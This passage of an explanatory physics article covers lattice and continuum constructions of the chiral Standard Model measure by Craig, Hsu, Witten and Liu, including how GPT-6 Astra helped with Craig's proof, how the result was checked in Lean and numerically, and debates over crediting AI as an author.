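Perturbation theory gives the same results for all four groups because it uses only rotations close to the identity. *Charge quantisation, monopoles and emergent symmetry in the Standard Model* (2025) explains that physicists can learn how these rotations combine from the gauge particles and their interactions with one another. The nontrivial powers of c are far from the identity, so taking a quotient doesn't change the group near the identity. Similarly, a short arc of a circle looks the same whether a full turn takes 360 degrees or 180.

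A new particle could narrow down the choice. *Phenomenology of Fractionally Charged Particles* (2025) considers particles whose charges are multiples of 1/6. A colorless particle with charge 1/6 would rule out every quotient and leave only q = 1. Magnetic monopoles also depend on the quotient, according to *Magnetic monopoles as probes of the global structure of the Standard Model* (2025). *The Great Wall of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the example of a magnetic charge that combines a weak part with half a unit of hypercharge. This charge is possible only for q = 2 and q = 6.

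A lattice theory has to specify the group, because each link can be any group element. The element c and the identity are the same link value for q = 6 but different values for q = 1. Experiments have not determined which group is correct, so Craig covers all four. Hsu chooses q = 6 for convenience, because φ then maps different group elements to different SU(5) matrices.

The quotients also allow more kinds of magnetic flux. In a theory with hypercharge alone, the total flux of z through a plane of the periodic lattice is 2π times an integer. In G_q it can be a multiple of 2π/q, if the color and weak parts of the field compensate for the fraction. A field with fractional flux cannot be split consistently into separate SU(3), SU(2) and U(1) fields over the whole lattice. Craig can still apply φ to it directly, because φ gives the same result for all the triples (g₃, g₂, z) that represent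 one element of G_q. The earlier electroweak measure of Kadoh and Kikukawa excluded all hypercharge flux.

### An extra entry for admissibility

The SU(5) measure requires every plaquette of φ(U) to be close to the identity. For q = 1, 2 or 3, the plaquettes of U itself need not be. For example, in the theory with q = 1, a plaquette equal to c has the weak part −1, which is as far from the identity as an SU(2) matrix can be, but its image in SU(5) is exactly the identity. The fermion measure would still exist for a field with such a plaquette, but the field would not be close to a smooth G₁ field.

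Craig excludes these cases by adding a sixth diagonal entry to the matrix that tests admissibility:

ι_q(g₃, g₂, z) = diag(z⁻² g₃, z³ g₂, z^q).

A configuration is admissible if ‖1 − ι_q(U(p))‖ < ε for every plaquette p. For the plaquette c, the new entry is e^(πi/3) if q = 1, e^(2πi/3) if q = 2, and −1 if q = 3. These are at distances 1, √3 and 2 from 1, far outside the bound. If q = 6, c is the identity and the entry is correctly e^(2πi) = 1.

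The entry must also be the same for all triples that represent the same element of G_q. Two such triples differ by a power of c^(6/q), whose hypercharge part is e^(2πi/q), and the qth power of this number is one. The additional entry can only make the test stricter, so the value of ε from the SU(5) theorem still works. The entry adds no fermion to the theory.

### Three generations

The three generations have identical gauge charges, so all three couple to the same links. Craig gives each generation its own set of fermion variables and multiplies the three measures. The phases also multiply, and the measure terms and currents add. If the generations don't interact directly and have the same constant phases, the fermion integral is the cube of the integral for one generation.

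The same step works for any number of generations, so the construction does not explain why nature has three.

### The Higgs field and fermion masses

Craig's theorem covers the gauge fields and massless fermions of the Standard Model, but not the Higgs field or the Yukawa interactions, which couple fermions to the Higgs field and give the fermions their masses. Hsu notes both omissions and specifies that Craig does not extend scalar fields, such as the Higgs, to continuous spacetime.

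The Standard Model needs these interactions because gauge invariance forbids ordinary mass terms. An electron mass term would combine the electron field, which has y = −3 and belongs to a weak doublet, with the positron field, which has y = 6 and no weak charge. The total hypercharge would be 3, and the weak charge would not cancel. The Higgs field is a weak doublet with y = 3, so its conjugate supplies what is missing. The hypercharges in the three kinds of Yukawa term add up to zero:

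- Electron: −3 + 6 − 3 = 0
- Down quark: 1 + 2 − 3 = 0
- Up quark: 1 − 4 + 3 = 0

Craig's measure still applies when a Higgs field and a gauge-invariant Yukawa term are added to the action. The Higgs field consists of two ordinary complex numbers at each lattice point, so handedness poses no problem for it. With the links and the Higgs field held fixed, the fermion integral on a finite lattice would still be finite and gauge-invariant. But Craig does not construct this larger theory or show how it behaves on fine lattices.

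Hsu includes both ingredients in a different construction, which keeps the fermions in continuous spacetime. Each lattice point has a Higgs doublet of bounded size, and three complex 3 × 3 matrices set the Yukawa couplings within and between generations. Hsu proves that, at a fixed lattice spacing, the path integral is finite and gauge-invariant for any finite values of these matrices. This result doesn't automatically apply to Craig's fermions, because Hsu compares the two constructions only with the Yukawa couplings set to zero.

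Hsu's version also has massless neutrinos, because it contains neither right-handed neutrinos nor Majorana mass terms, which could give neutrinos mass without right-handed partners. But experiments have shown that at least two kinds of neutrino have mass. Witten's path integral for general chiral gauge theories, published the same month, has no Higgs field.

### Conditions for other SU(N) theories

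The construction also works for other groups SU(N) if the left-handed fermions meet two conditions. First, the cubic gauge anomaly must cancel, which makes the sum over refinements converge. The second condition comes from the proof that the phases around closed loops agree, and it concerns the SU(2) subgroup that rotates two of the N colors and leaves the rest fixed. The fermions split into multiplets of this subgroup, and each kind of multiplet with an even number of components must occur an even number of times.

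This condition provides the color conjugation that fixes the return phase, which must square to +1. Multiplets with an odd number of components have such a conjugation. For those with an even number, the conjugation C squares to −1, so Craig combines two copies with vectors v and w:

J(v, w) = (Cw, −Cv).

Applying J twice gives (−C²v, −C²w) = (v, w), as required. The 10 + 5-bar of SU(5) contains four doublets and seven singlets, so its doublets form two pairs.

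Two large families meet both conditions:

- For N ≥ 5, one antisymmetric two-index tensor and N − 4 antifundamentals. An antifundamental is a multiplet of N fields with the opposite of the basic color charge. SU(5) with the 10 + 5-bar is the first member.
- For N ≥ 3, one symmetric two-index tensor and N + 4 antifundamentals.

In these families, canceling the anomaly makes the number of doublets even. Each tensor contains N − 2 doublets and each antifundamental contains one, so the totals are 2N − 6 and 2N + 2.

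All vectorlike theories also qualify. For SU(2), the conditions allow exactly the real representations, for which Suzuki had already constructed a measure. Craig can also restrict any of these SU(N) measures to another compact group that maps into SU(N), as in the Standard Model. The admissibility bound may depend on N and on the fermions, but not on the lattice size.

### Testing a theory by counting charges

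For N ≥ 3, Craig reduces both conditions to counting charges. In the first test, three colors have charges 1, 1 and −2 and any others have charge 0. The cubes of the charges of all fermion components must sum to zero. One such test is enough because SU(N) has only one independent cubic anomaly. In the second test, two colors have charges 1 and −1, the others have charge 0, and every odd charge must occur an even number of times.

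SU(3) with the symmetric 6 and seven antitriplets passes both tests. In the first test, the components of the 6 are pairs of colors. Three have charge 2, two have charge −1 and one has charge −4, so their cubes add up to 24 − 2 − 64 = −42. Each antitriplet has charges −1, −1 and 2, whose cubes add up to 6, so the seven antitriplets contribute 42 and the total is zero. In the second test, charge 1 occurs eight times, once in the 6 and once in each antitriplet. Charge −1 also occurs eight times, and there are no larger odd charges.

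SU(3) with a 10 and 27 antitriplets passes only the first test. This 10 consists of symmetric triples of colors and is unrelated to the 10 of SU(5). In the first test, four of its components have charge 3, three have charge 0, two have charge −3 and one has charge −6, so the sum of cubes is 108 − 54 − 216 = −162. The antitriplets contribute 27 · 6 = 162, and the anomaly cancels. It fails the second test because only one component, the triple whose three colors all have charge 1, has charge 3.

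| SU(3) fermions | Sum of cubes | Components with charge 1 | Components with charge 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7(3-bar) | −42 + 42 = 0 | 8 | 0 | passes both tests |
| 10 + 27(3-bar) | −162 + 162 = 0 | 29 | 1 | fails the second test |
| Two copies of 10 + 27(3-bar) | −324 + 324 = 0 | 58 | 2 | passes both tests |

A single copy of the theory contains 28 doublets, which can be paired, and one four-component multiplet, which has no partner. A second copy supplies the partner.

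Failing the second test means only that Craig's proof does not apply. According to Witten, if the ordinary anomalies cancel and the group is simply connected, as SU(3) is, the only remaining anomaly depends on whether the number of fermion zero modes in an instanton field is even or odd. With one instanton, the 10 has 15 zero modes and the antitriplets have 27. The total, 42, is even, so the single copy is free of anomalies. Witten's construction, which also keeps the fermions in continuous spacetime, therefore covers the theory. Craig considers it plausible that the overlap measure extends to more anomaly-free theories, but does not prove it.

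## How Craig and GPT-6 Astra worked out the proof, and how it was checked

Craig has described the collaboration twice, in the preprint's acknowledgments and in the guest post that OpenAI published. In both accounts, Craig supplied the strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the proof. The press reports retell the post, so Craig is the only source for who did what.

### From a strategy to a proof

Craig wanted to extend Lüscher's abelian result by comparing the same gauge field on finer and finer lattices, but could not prove that this always worked. The measure has to exist for every admissible field, on lattices of every size and around every closed loop, so a proof that covers only smooth fields or small loops is not enough.

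According to Newsroom America, Craig credits Astra in particular with suggesting the right way to carry a given set of links to finer lattices, and with showing that the comparisons between those lattices converge to a definite answer. A plausible strategy could have failed at either point, just as shrinking the potential fails for nonabelian fields.

The strategy itself also changed. Craig reports several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts before the current proof took shape. 

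The preprint is about 120 pages long, and roughly half of it is appendices with detailed constructions and estimates. It combines sections Craig wrote with extensive rewrites of a proof Astra had written. Craig and colleagues proposed the tests of the method, and Astra carried them out and wrote the supplements that document some of them.

智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the post, cites a researcher on X who saw in this work a new division of labor, in which physicists choose the direction and AI works out the mathematics. This only partly fits Craig's account, because Astra also proposed a piece of the construction, which is closer to a coauthor's work than to filling in details.

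### The lattice experts

Three specialists in lattice field theory, Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir, reviewed Astra's proof before publication. Craig says their probing questions helped build confidence in the result. According to the acknowledgments, Golterman and Shamir gave their time and asked questions throughout the project, and Kronfeld contributed expertise and commented on the manuscript.

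Golterman and Shamir were demanding reviewers to choose, because both had found serious problems in rival constructions and know better than almost anyone how such constructions fail. Their long experience with them makes it less likely that Craig and Astra repeated a familiar mistake.

Craig thanks the experts for their questions and comments but does not say what they concluded, and none of them is a coauthor, so their involvement is still not an endorsement.

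### The Lean formalization

One of the checks on the proof uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean spells out every inference. A small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

The formalization follows a *Mathematical companion* to the preprint. The companion contains the mathematical statements for SU(5) and for its restriction to the four possible Standard Model groups. Craig does not mention the other SU(N) theories in describing the companion.

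The Lean code's sixteen modules all compiled without errors or warnings. Compiling alone would be weak evidence, because Lean still compiles code, with a warning, when an author writes "sorry" in place of a proof step. Craig reports that the formal proofs contain no such placeholders.

A proof would also compile if its author had declared the desired result to be an axiom. A separate check therefore listed the axioms behind the proofs and found none beyond Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these let one treat equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as a single object, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians use all three routinely.

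Finally, Astra ran the finished proofs through the kernel again. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and such a program could in principle add a result to Lean's records without a valid proof, but rechecking the proofs rules this out.

These checks matter especially for this proof because many constants must stay the same as the lattice becomes finer, including the gap g and the constant in the bound on the comparison terms B_n. That bound shrinks by a factor of 81 with each refinement. If the constant in front of it grew by a factor of 81 at each level, the bound would not shrink, and the proof of convergence would fail. A referee could miss such a dependence in sixty pages of estimates, but the kernel rejects a proof that contains one, as long as the formal statement requires the constant to be the same at every level.

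### What Lean leaves to physicists

Lean settles whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. Someone still has to confirm that the code expresses what the physicist meant, and small differences in wording can matter. Consider these two statements about the admissibility bound:

- For every lattice size, there is a positive ε for which the measure exists.
- There is a positive ε for which the measure exists on lattices of every size.

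Craig's theorem needs a single ε that works for all lattice sizes. A statement that lets ε depend on the size could also have a flawless formal proof, but then ε might shrink toward zero as the lattice grew, leaving almost no admissible fields on a large lattice.

Definitions carry the same risk. If the Hermitian Wilson operator H had a 3 in place of the 1, the overlap operator would describe five massless particles, but Lean would still accept any correct proof about it.

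Craig notes that the checks verify the formal statements "under their recorded assumptions". A formal theorem can include assumptions, and the kernel doesn't check whether they hold. These assumptions are part of the theorem's statement, so they don't appear in the list of axioms.

AI agents compared the Lean code, including its assumptions, with the companion. Craig reports no human review of this comparison, which is the part of the verification that would benefit most from one. Such a review would take much less work than refereeing the proof, because the reader would only have to examine the definitions, the assumptions and the final statements. The kernel has already checked the steps in between. Physicists who don't know Lean can compare the companion directly with the preprint. The supplement *Lean verification of the mathematical companion* contains the source code, the software versions,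 the verification records and the agents' review.

Lean verification would not settle the physics even if the translation were perfect. Craig writes that much more can go wrong in physics than a faulty deduction. For example, a formal proof that the Eichten-Preskill model respects the gauge symmetry would have been correct, but the model still failed to remove the unwanted partners. Lean can confirm that Craig's measure is smooth, local and gauge-invariant, but physicists have to work out whether a theory with this measure has the other properties that the Standard Model needs.

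### A test in two dimensions

The supplement *A two-dimensional chiral SU(5) measure* repeats the construction on a lattice with one space dimension and one time dimension, so that the theory can be compared with numbers calculated directly, which would be very hard in four dimensions.

This is because in two dimensions a fermion field has two spin components instead of four, and a lattice with ten points in each direction has 100 points instead of 10,000. The table's rough count assumes fifteen fermion fields in both cases and 16 bytes for each complex number.

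| Lattice | Components of a fermion field | Memory for one full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, 10 points per side | 3,000 | 144 megabytes |
| The same, refined once | 27,000 | 12 gigabytes |
| Four dimensions, 10 points per side | 600,000 | 5.8 terabytes |
| The same, refined once | 48.6 million | 38,000 terabytes |

An ordinary computer can find all the eigenvectors of a matrix with 3,000 rows. It can then calculate the projector and the phases without using any of the estimates in the proof.

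The spin example shows how a computer can obtain a return phase in this way. Instead of solving the transport equation, one divides the circle at 60 degrees into equal steps and projects the eigenvector v(β) = (√3/2, e^(iβ)/2) at each step onto the next one. A step of size Δ multiplies the vector by the inner product

(v(β + Δ), v(β)) = 3/4 + e^(−iΔ)/4.

With four steps of 90 degrees, each factor is (3 − i)/4 and has a phase of about −18.4 degrees, so the total is −73.7 degrees. The total is −88.4 degrees with 12 steps and −89.8 degrees with 36, approaching the exact return phase of −90 degrees. For lattice fermions, each inner product becomes the determinant of a matrix that compares two bases. This matrix has about 1,500 rows on the smallest lattice in the table.

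According to Craig, the supplement uses specified examples to compare directly evaluated currents with the full phase of a determinant and with the gauge response, which is the change in the fermion integral when the color axes rotate. The phase is relevant to integrability, and the gauge response is relevant to the divergence equation.

These comparisons can catch errors that the Lean check can't. If the definitions of the current's phase W and the return phase 𝒯 both had the same wrong sign, the formal theorem W = 𝒯 would still hold, but neither phase would match the one calculated from the eigenvectors. In the spin example, both definitions would give +90 degrees, while the calculation would give −90.

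The two-dimensional construction also has an explicit admissible domain, so one can choose a particular field and confirm that the construction covers it. In four dimensions, Craig proves only that some positive ε exists.

However, a two-dimensional model cannot test the cubic cancellation within the 10 + 5-bar, on which convergence in four dimensions depends. In two dimensions, the gauge anomaly depends on the squares of the charges, which cannot cancel among left-handed fields alone. A chiral theory must therefore balance left-handed fields against right-handed ones with different charges. For a single force, charges of 3 and 4 on the left can balance a charge of 5 on the right, since 9 + 16 = 25.

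The two-dimensional check also doesn't cover instantons, because SU(5) fields on a two-dimensional periodic lattice have none when their plaquettes are close enough to the identity. The fermion and antifermion spaces therefore always have equal dimensions. On a four-dimensional lattice, the two spaces can have different dimensions, and the measure must exist in those cases too. The numerical agreement supports the general method and its signs and factors, but the evidence for these four-dimensional features is the proof.

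### A derivation in the opposite order

Craig thinks that deriving a result in a second way is perhaps the most convincing check in theoretical physics. The main proof starts with a local rule for how the phase of the measure changes, shows that the rule is consistent around every loop, and then constructs the measure. The alternative derivation builds a measure directly from a simple reference state. It makes auxiliary choices in each local region and averages the resulting phase corrections.

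An inner product with a reference state can fix a vector's phase by measuring it relative to that state. In the spin example, with (1, 0) as the reference state, requiring a positive inner product selects v(β) = (√3/2, e^(iβ)/2) from the eigenvectors that differ only by a phase. This fixes the phase without carrying a vector along a path. The rule fails at the south pole, where the eigenvector is orthogonal to (1, 0), so one reference state might not work everywhere.

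The two measures Craig obtained agree up to exponentially local counterterms. They can therefore differ by a factor e^(if(U)), where f is a local function. Including this factor is equivalent to adding local terms to the force field's action.

Such a factor also leaves the phases around closed loops unchanged. On the circle at 60 degrees, multiplying v(β) by e^(0.1i sin β) changes the measure term from −1/4 to −1/4 − 0.1 cos β per unit of longitude. The cosine term adds up to zero over a full turn, so the return phase is still −90 degrees.

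There was no reason to expect exact agreement, because even the main construction contains arbitrary choices, such as the weights that blend the color spaces of neighboring lattice points. A disagreement about the phase around a closed loop would have been far more serious, because no counterterm could have corrected it.

The check is strong because an error in the long chain of comparisons would probably not reappear in a derivation that doesn't use them. It is less likely to catch a mistake in the shared starting point, since both derivations construct a measure for the same overlap fermions. It is also the hardest of the three checks for outsiders to assess, because Craig describes the alternative derivation in one paragraph and names supplements for the Lean formalization and the two-dimensional test but not for this derivation.

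### One author, and other ways to credit an AI

Craig is the preprint's only named author. The title page lists OpenAI among Craig's affiliations, along with the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and the physics department at Santa Barbara, and OpenAI describes Craig as a visiting scientist. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model can do original physics, and nobody independent has published an account of Astra's role, so the existing account should be treated with some caution. This conflict of interest matters little for the theorem, because other people can examine the proof and run the Lean code.

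The acknowledgments call both Astra and the human experts "essential to this result". Astra is not listed as an author, and neither are Golterman and Shamir, who followed the project from beginning to end. Astra's omission follows the usual rule in publishing. As the blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains, most publishers accept the Committee on Publication Ethics' position that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

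Others have handled the problem differently. In February 2026 four theoretical physicists published a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that Weil was included "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. Craig's preprint mentions Weil only to thank him for encouragement.

The technical paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. It is about the Erdős unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. When a blog post named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company. *Authorship in the AI Age* agrees with him in this case but predicts that authorship will be harder to decide in others.

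Many mathematicians want to reserve authorship for people. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, affirms "the humanity of authorship". Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that thousands have signed it. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. The blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration takes a political position and does not claim to deduce it from a universal concept of the author.

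Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI system that nobody can hold morally responsible for its contributions does not qualify as an author, however large those contributions are. The scientists who use it must oversee its work, disclose what it did, and answer questions about the result. By this standard Craig's solution is right, but it gives a single author a great deal to answer for, because Astra wrote most of the detailed argument that others will want to question.

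Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed accounts of AI use. The essay's own disclosure, given as an example, names the model and lists each task, down to recalling words from their definitions. Craig is unusually frank in the acknowledgments about who led the proof, but does not say which individual sections or lemmas came from Craig and which from Astra. The preprint does not show, for example, which of them first thought of comparing the fifteen fields with their conjugates.

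## The constructions by Hsu and Witten that followed

By the end of November 2026, physicists outside the project had published at least four papers about Craig's construction or the overlap fermions it uses. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study writes that Craig overcame the remaining difficulties "with the aid of several new ideas", and describes a variant that does not put the fermions on the lattice. Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University independently proposed the same variant in October, while Witten was still writing.

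In this variant, only the gauge field is described by finitely many variables. A rule turns each admissible link configuration U into a continuous gauge field, and the fermions move through that field in continuous spacetime. The fermions have infinitely many modes, but for a fixed gauge field their integral is a single complex number, Z_F(U). The path integral is then over the links alone. With ten points in each direction and twelve parameters per Standard Model link, it has 480,000 variables.

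Witten's construction relies on two facts. The first is that admissible lattice fields have continuous interpolations, which Craig also uses. The second is that in continuous spacetime, the fermion integral has a definite value for every gauge field if the fermions are free of all anomalies. Witten notes that part of Craig's proof consists of new derivations of results behind the second fact.

### The eta invariant

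Let D₊ be the continuum Dirac operator acting on fermions of one handedness. The absolute value of its determinant is easy to define, because it is the square root of the determinant of D₊†D₊, which has no negative eigenvalues. Witten obtains the determinant's phase from the eta invariant, which measures how far an operator's positive eigenvalues outnumber its negative ones.

Both kinds are infinite in number, so simple counting gives infinity minus infinity. The definition therefore damps the large eigenvalues λ and then removes the damping:

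η = lim_{t→0} Σ e^(−t|λ|) sign(λ).

Zero eigenvalues count as positive. For example, if the eigenvalues are n + c for all integers n, with c between 0 and 1, the sum gives η = 1 − 2c. For c = 1/2, the eigenvalues are symmetric about zero and η is 0. For c = 1/4, the eigenvalues are ..., −7/4, −3/4, 1/4, 5/4, ..., and η is 1/2. As c increases past 1, one eigenvalue crosses from negative to positive and η jumps from −1 to +1. The phase e^(−iπη) is −1 on both sides of the jump, so it varies smoothly.

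The relevant operator is defined on a five-dimensional space Y whose boundary is the four-dimensional spacetime, with the gauge field extended into Y. If spacetime is a torus, Y can be built by filling in one of the four circles with a disk, as long as the fermions change sign around that circle. Any continuous path from the zero field to the given gauge field then defines a field inside the disk.

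Now put a heavy fermion in Y. If its mass has the right sign, it has one massless state, which stays on the boundary and has a single handedness, as on Kaplan's domain walls. To keep the fermion integral finite, Witten divides by the integral for a regulator particle of very large mass M. Each eigenvalue λ of the five-dimensional Dirac operator then contributes a factor

(m − iλ)/(M − iλ).

For m = M this factor is 1. As m changes from M to −M, the phase of the factor turns by −π if λ is positive and by +π if λ is negative, provided that λ is much smaller than M. The phases add up to −πη(Y), and the boundary contributes the absolute value. The result is

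Z_F = |det D₊| e^(−iπη(Y)).

The five-dimensional theory allows an ordinary mass term for fermions of any charge, so it has no anomaly. If the four-dimensional theory has an anomaly, the right-hand side depends on the choice of Y. Two choices with the same boundary can be glued into a closed five-dimensional space, and their results differ by the factor e^(−iπη) computed on that space. The formula therefore defines a four-dimensional theory only if this factor is 1 for every closed space and every gauge field on it.

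The 10 + 5-bar passes this test because every closed five-dimensional space with an SU(5) field is the boundary of a six-dimensional one. An index theorem of Atiyah, Patodi and Singer then gives η as −2 times an integer plus a term proportional to the ordinary anomaly. That anomaly cancels, so the factor is 1.

### From links to a continuous field

Witten builds the continuous field one hypercube at a time. A hypercube has 16 corners and 32 edges, and each edge carries a link matrix. A suitable choice of color axes makes 15 of these matrices the identity and puts the other 17 within 3ε of it, where ε is the admissibility bound. A matrix this close to the identity has a unique small logarithm, which gives a constant gauge field along its edge.

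Witten then extends the field from the edges into the squares, then into the cubes, and finally into the hypercube. At each stage he solves the Yang-Mills equations, the nonabelian version of Maxwell's equations, with the field on the boundary already known. For weak fields there is exactly one small solution in a suitable gauge. Because this solution is unique, neighboring hypercubes fit together. Their fields on a shared face come from the same links, so they can differ only by a change of axes.

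The resulting field reproduces every link exactly, but its derivatives jump where hypercubes meet. Craig's interpolation is smooth but not exact. Witten credits Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, with suggesting a version that is both. This version compresses the field into the interior of each cell, so that near a face the field doesn't change in the perpendicular direction. In the acknowledgments, Witten also thanks the model for help with many details.

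Witten explains that the doublers don't return when a computer evaluates the formula, because the calculation can use squares of Dirac operators, which contain second derivatives. On a lattice with spacing a, the usual second difference multiplies a wave of momentum p by −(2 − 2cos ap)/a². At p = π/a this factor is −4/a², whereas the first difference that produces the doublers gives zero. The squared operator in five dimensions determines λ², and the average of the original operator in the corresponding eigenvector gives the sign of λ. These are enough to compute η.

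### Instantons and curved spacetime

A torus with a nonzero instanton number is not the boundary of any Y over which the gauge field extends. Witten therefore adds reference spacetimes that bring the total instanton number to zero. Together with the torus, they form such a boundary, so the formula gives the phase relative to the references. Choosing the phases of the references amounts to choosing the θ angles, including the discrete ones.

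Witten's construction also works in curved spacetime. Craig's lattice is a flat, periodic grid, while Witten allows any compact four-dimensional space on which fermions can be defined. Because gravity exists, Witten considers this part of what it means for the Standard Model to be consistent. The lattice then consists of four-dimensional analogues of tetrahedra, which one can subdivide indefinitely without flattening them, because only twelve shapes ever occur. The curvature is a fixed background, so this is not a quantum theory of gravity.

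Curved spacetime adds a condition, because a mixed anomaly between hypercharge and gravity has to cancel as well. This requires the charges themselves, not only their cubes, to add up to zero. One Standard Model generation satisfies it:

3(−4) + 6(1) + 6 + 3(2) + 2(−3) = 0.

In the abelian theory with charges 3, 4, 5 and −6, the cubes of the charges add up to zero but the charges themselves add up to 6, so the theory can be consistent on a flat torus but not on every curved spacetime.

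### How Hsu defines the determinant

Hsu takes the continuous gauge field from Craig's paper but not the overlap measure, so the bound on the plaquettes only has to be strict enough for the interpolation. The Higgs field also starts on the lattice, and Hsu extends it to continuous spacetime by carrying the doublets from nearby lattice points and averaging them.

The operator D₊ maps fields of one handedness to fields of the other. Its determinant depends on a choice of basis in both spaces. Without that choice, it is an element of a one-dimensional complex space, the determinant line, rather than a number. Each gauge field has its own line. Hsu needs a way to measure length on each line, which gives the magnitude of the determinant, and a way to compare phases on different lines.

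The length comes from zeta regularization, a method for assigning a finite value to an infinite product. For an operator P with positive eigenvalues λ, one forms the sum ζ(z) = Σ λ^(−z), which converges for large z, continues it to z = 0, and sets

det P = e^(−ζ′(0)).

If there are finitely many eigenvalues, exp(−ζ′(0)) is their ordinary product. For the eigenvalues 2 and 3, ζ′(0) is −log 2 − log 3, so the result is 6. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and so on, the ordinary product diverges, but exp(−ζ′(0)) is √(2π), or about 2.51. Applying this method to D₊†D₊ gives the square of the magnitude of the determinant of D₊.

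Hsu chooses the phase at a reference gauge field and carries it to other fields with the Bismut-Freed connection, a continuum relative of projector transport. The connection's curvature is proportional to the ordinary anomaly, so it vanishes for the 10 + 5-bar. The phase around a loop that cannot shrink to a point also equals one, by the same classification of SU(5) fields that Witten uses. Hsu therefore needs no counterpart of Craig's measure current. This agrees with Lüscher's earlier finding that a current of zero is correct in the limit of very smooth fields.

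The transport can pass through any smooth SU(5) gauge field, including those that do not come from admissible links. Separate regions of admissible fields therefore share one reference phase if their interpolated fields have the same SU(5) topology. Craig's theorem, by contrast, leaves a constant undetermined in each separate region.

Witten sent Hsu a draft before publication. In a revised version dated 6 November 2026, Hsu shows that transport and the eta invariant give the same relative phases once the conventions match.

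### Zero modes and particle masses

The continuum fermions make some physical consequences easy to see. In a weak-force field with instanton number one, the fermion integral for three generations vanishes unless the measured quantity contains at least twelve fermion fields, nine for quarks and three for leptons. The corresponding process changes both baryon number and lepton number by three. The weak force is known to behave this way, so any construction of the Standard Model must reproduce it.

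The Yukawa interactions in Hsu's theory produce new divergences. A closed fermion loop with n Yukawa interactions contains an integral over momenta p that behaves like ∫ p^(3−n) dp at large p, so it diverges for n up to 4. Gauge invariance rules out the divergences with odd n. The divergence for n = 2 changes the Higgs field's mass and kinetic term, and the one for n = 4 changes its self-interaction. Hsu suppresses high-energy modes wherever a Yukawa interaction occurs, subtracts these divergences, and then removes the suppression while keeping the lattice spacing fixed.

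Hsu doesn't prove that the resulting path integral, though finite, is nonzero, which matters because every prediction divides by it.

Hsu used GPT and Claude models extensively and takes responsibility for the results. The acknowledgments describe the technical details in the appendix as "entirely AI-led", with GPT Astra doing most of the work and Claude and other models checking it. Those details include the estimates behind the Yukawa result and the comparison with Craig's fermions, so they deserve particular scrutiny.

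### What the free massive test covers

Hsu first compares overlap and continuum fermions in the simple case of one fermion with both handednesses and a constant mass m in a flat gauge field. Craig's theory contains no masses, so Hsu adds the standard mass term for overlap fermions.

At each momentum p, the overlap determinant with the mass, divided by the one without it, is

[1 + m²G(p)]²,

where G(p) approaches the continuum value 1/p² as the lattice becomes finer. Hsu takes the logarithm and removes the terms proportional to m² and m⁴ from both versions, because these correspond to adjustable terms in the action of the Higgs field. The rest begins with

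(2/3) m⁶ Σ 1/p⁶.

This sum over momenta converges in four dimensions, so the overlap result tends to the continuum one. Calculations on lattices with 16 to 64 points per side illustrate the convergence.

The test confirms that the two kinds of fermion respond to a mass in the same way after identical subtractions. It doesn't test Craig's measure, because a fermion with both handednesses needs no special phase. It also leaves out varying gauge fields and the chiral Yukawa interaction of the Standard Model.

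Hsu therefore adds a comparison for massless chiral fermions. In smooth, weak gauge fields, their determinants agree up to local terms that one can absorb into the action. The comparison uses the original smooth field in both cases, but Hsu's construction first samples that field on the links and then interpolates it. The proof for this last step assumed a bound on the interpolation error.

### Matching the two determinants

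Zhengwen Liu of Southeast University in Nanjing proved the missing bound for Craig's interpolation and extended the comparison to stronger fields. The comparison is about whether Craig's fermion integral and the continuum one assign the same relative weights to different gauge fields as the lattice spacing a goes to zero. Agreement around closed loops would not be enough to show this, because the two integrals could still differ by a factor e^(if(U)).

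Liu's theorem covers one SU(5) generation under these assumptions:

- Spacetime is a flat torus of fixed size L, and the fermions change sign around at least one of its circles.
- The gauge field is smooth and has trivial topology, so there are no instantons.
- The Dirac operator has no zero modes, and its smallest singular value stays above a fixed positive number. This gap is separate from the gap of H in Craig's proof.
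- There are no Yukawa interactions.

Liu changes the gauge field slightly and compares the responses of log Z_F. The two phases respond equally, up to an error at most proportional to a/L. The magnitudes agree to the same accuracy after Liu subtracts a multiple of the gauge field's own action. The coefficient of this term is

2 [log(a²μ²)/(24π²) + 0.0144],

where μ is the mass scale used in zeta regularization. Such a term only changes the value of the gauge coupling.

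The phase needs no subtraction because of the color-trace identity that made Craig's sum converge. Contributions with up to four generators affect only the magnitude, so the phase depends only on those with five or more, and a fermion loop with five propagators already converges in four dimensions.

The theorem also covers fields for which perturbation theory fails. In one hypercharge field, successive approximations to the phase response were 0.28, −0.37, −0.003, −0.88 and 1.23, with no sign of settling down. The correct continuum value is about 1.240. Liu calculated the overlap response directly:

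| Points per side | Difference from the continuum phase response |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.127 |
| 32 | 0.0317 |
| 64 | 0.0079 |

Doubling the number of points reduces the difference by a factor of four, which is faster than the theorem guarantees. The calculation leaves out the interpolation and Craig's measure term, which Liu estimates to be of order (a/L)⁶ for this field. It therefore tests the overlap determinant but not the measure current, which was Craig's main achievement.

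Liu also examined a modified interpolation that Hsu introduced to obtain reflection positivity, which keeps the gauge field constant across thin layers next to the boundaries between hypercubes. The phases still match, but the logarithm in the subtracted term gains an extra factor, about 6.8 when each layer is 5 percent of the lattice spacing thick. Comparing two interpolations therefore requires holding the measured coupling fixed rather than the number in the lattice action.

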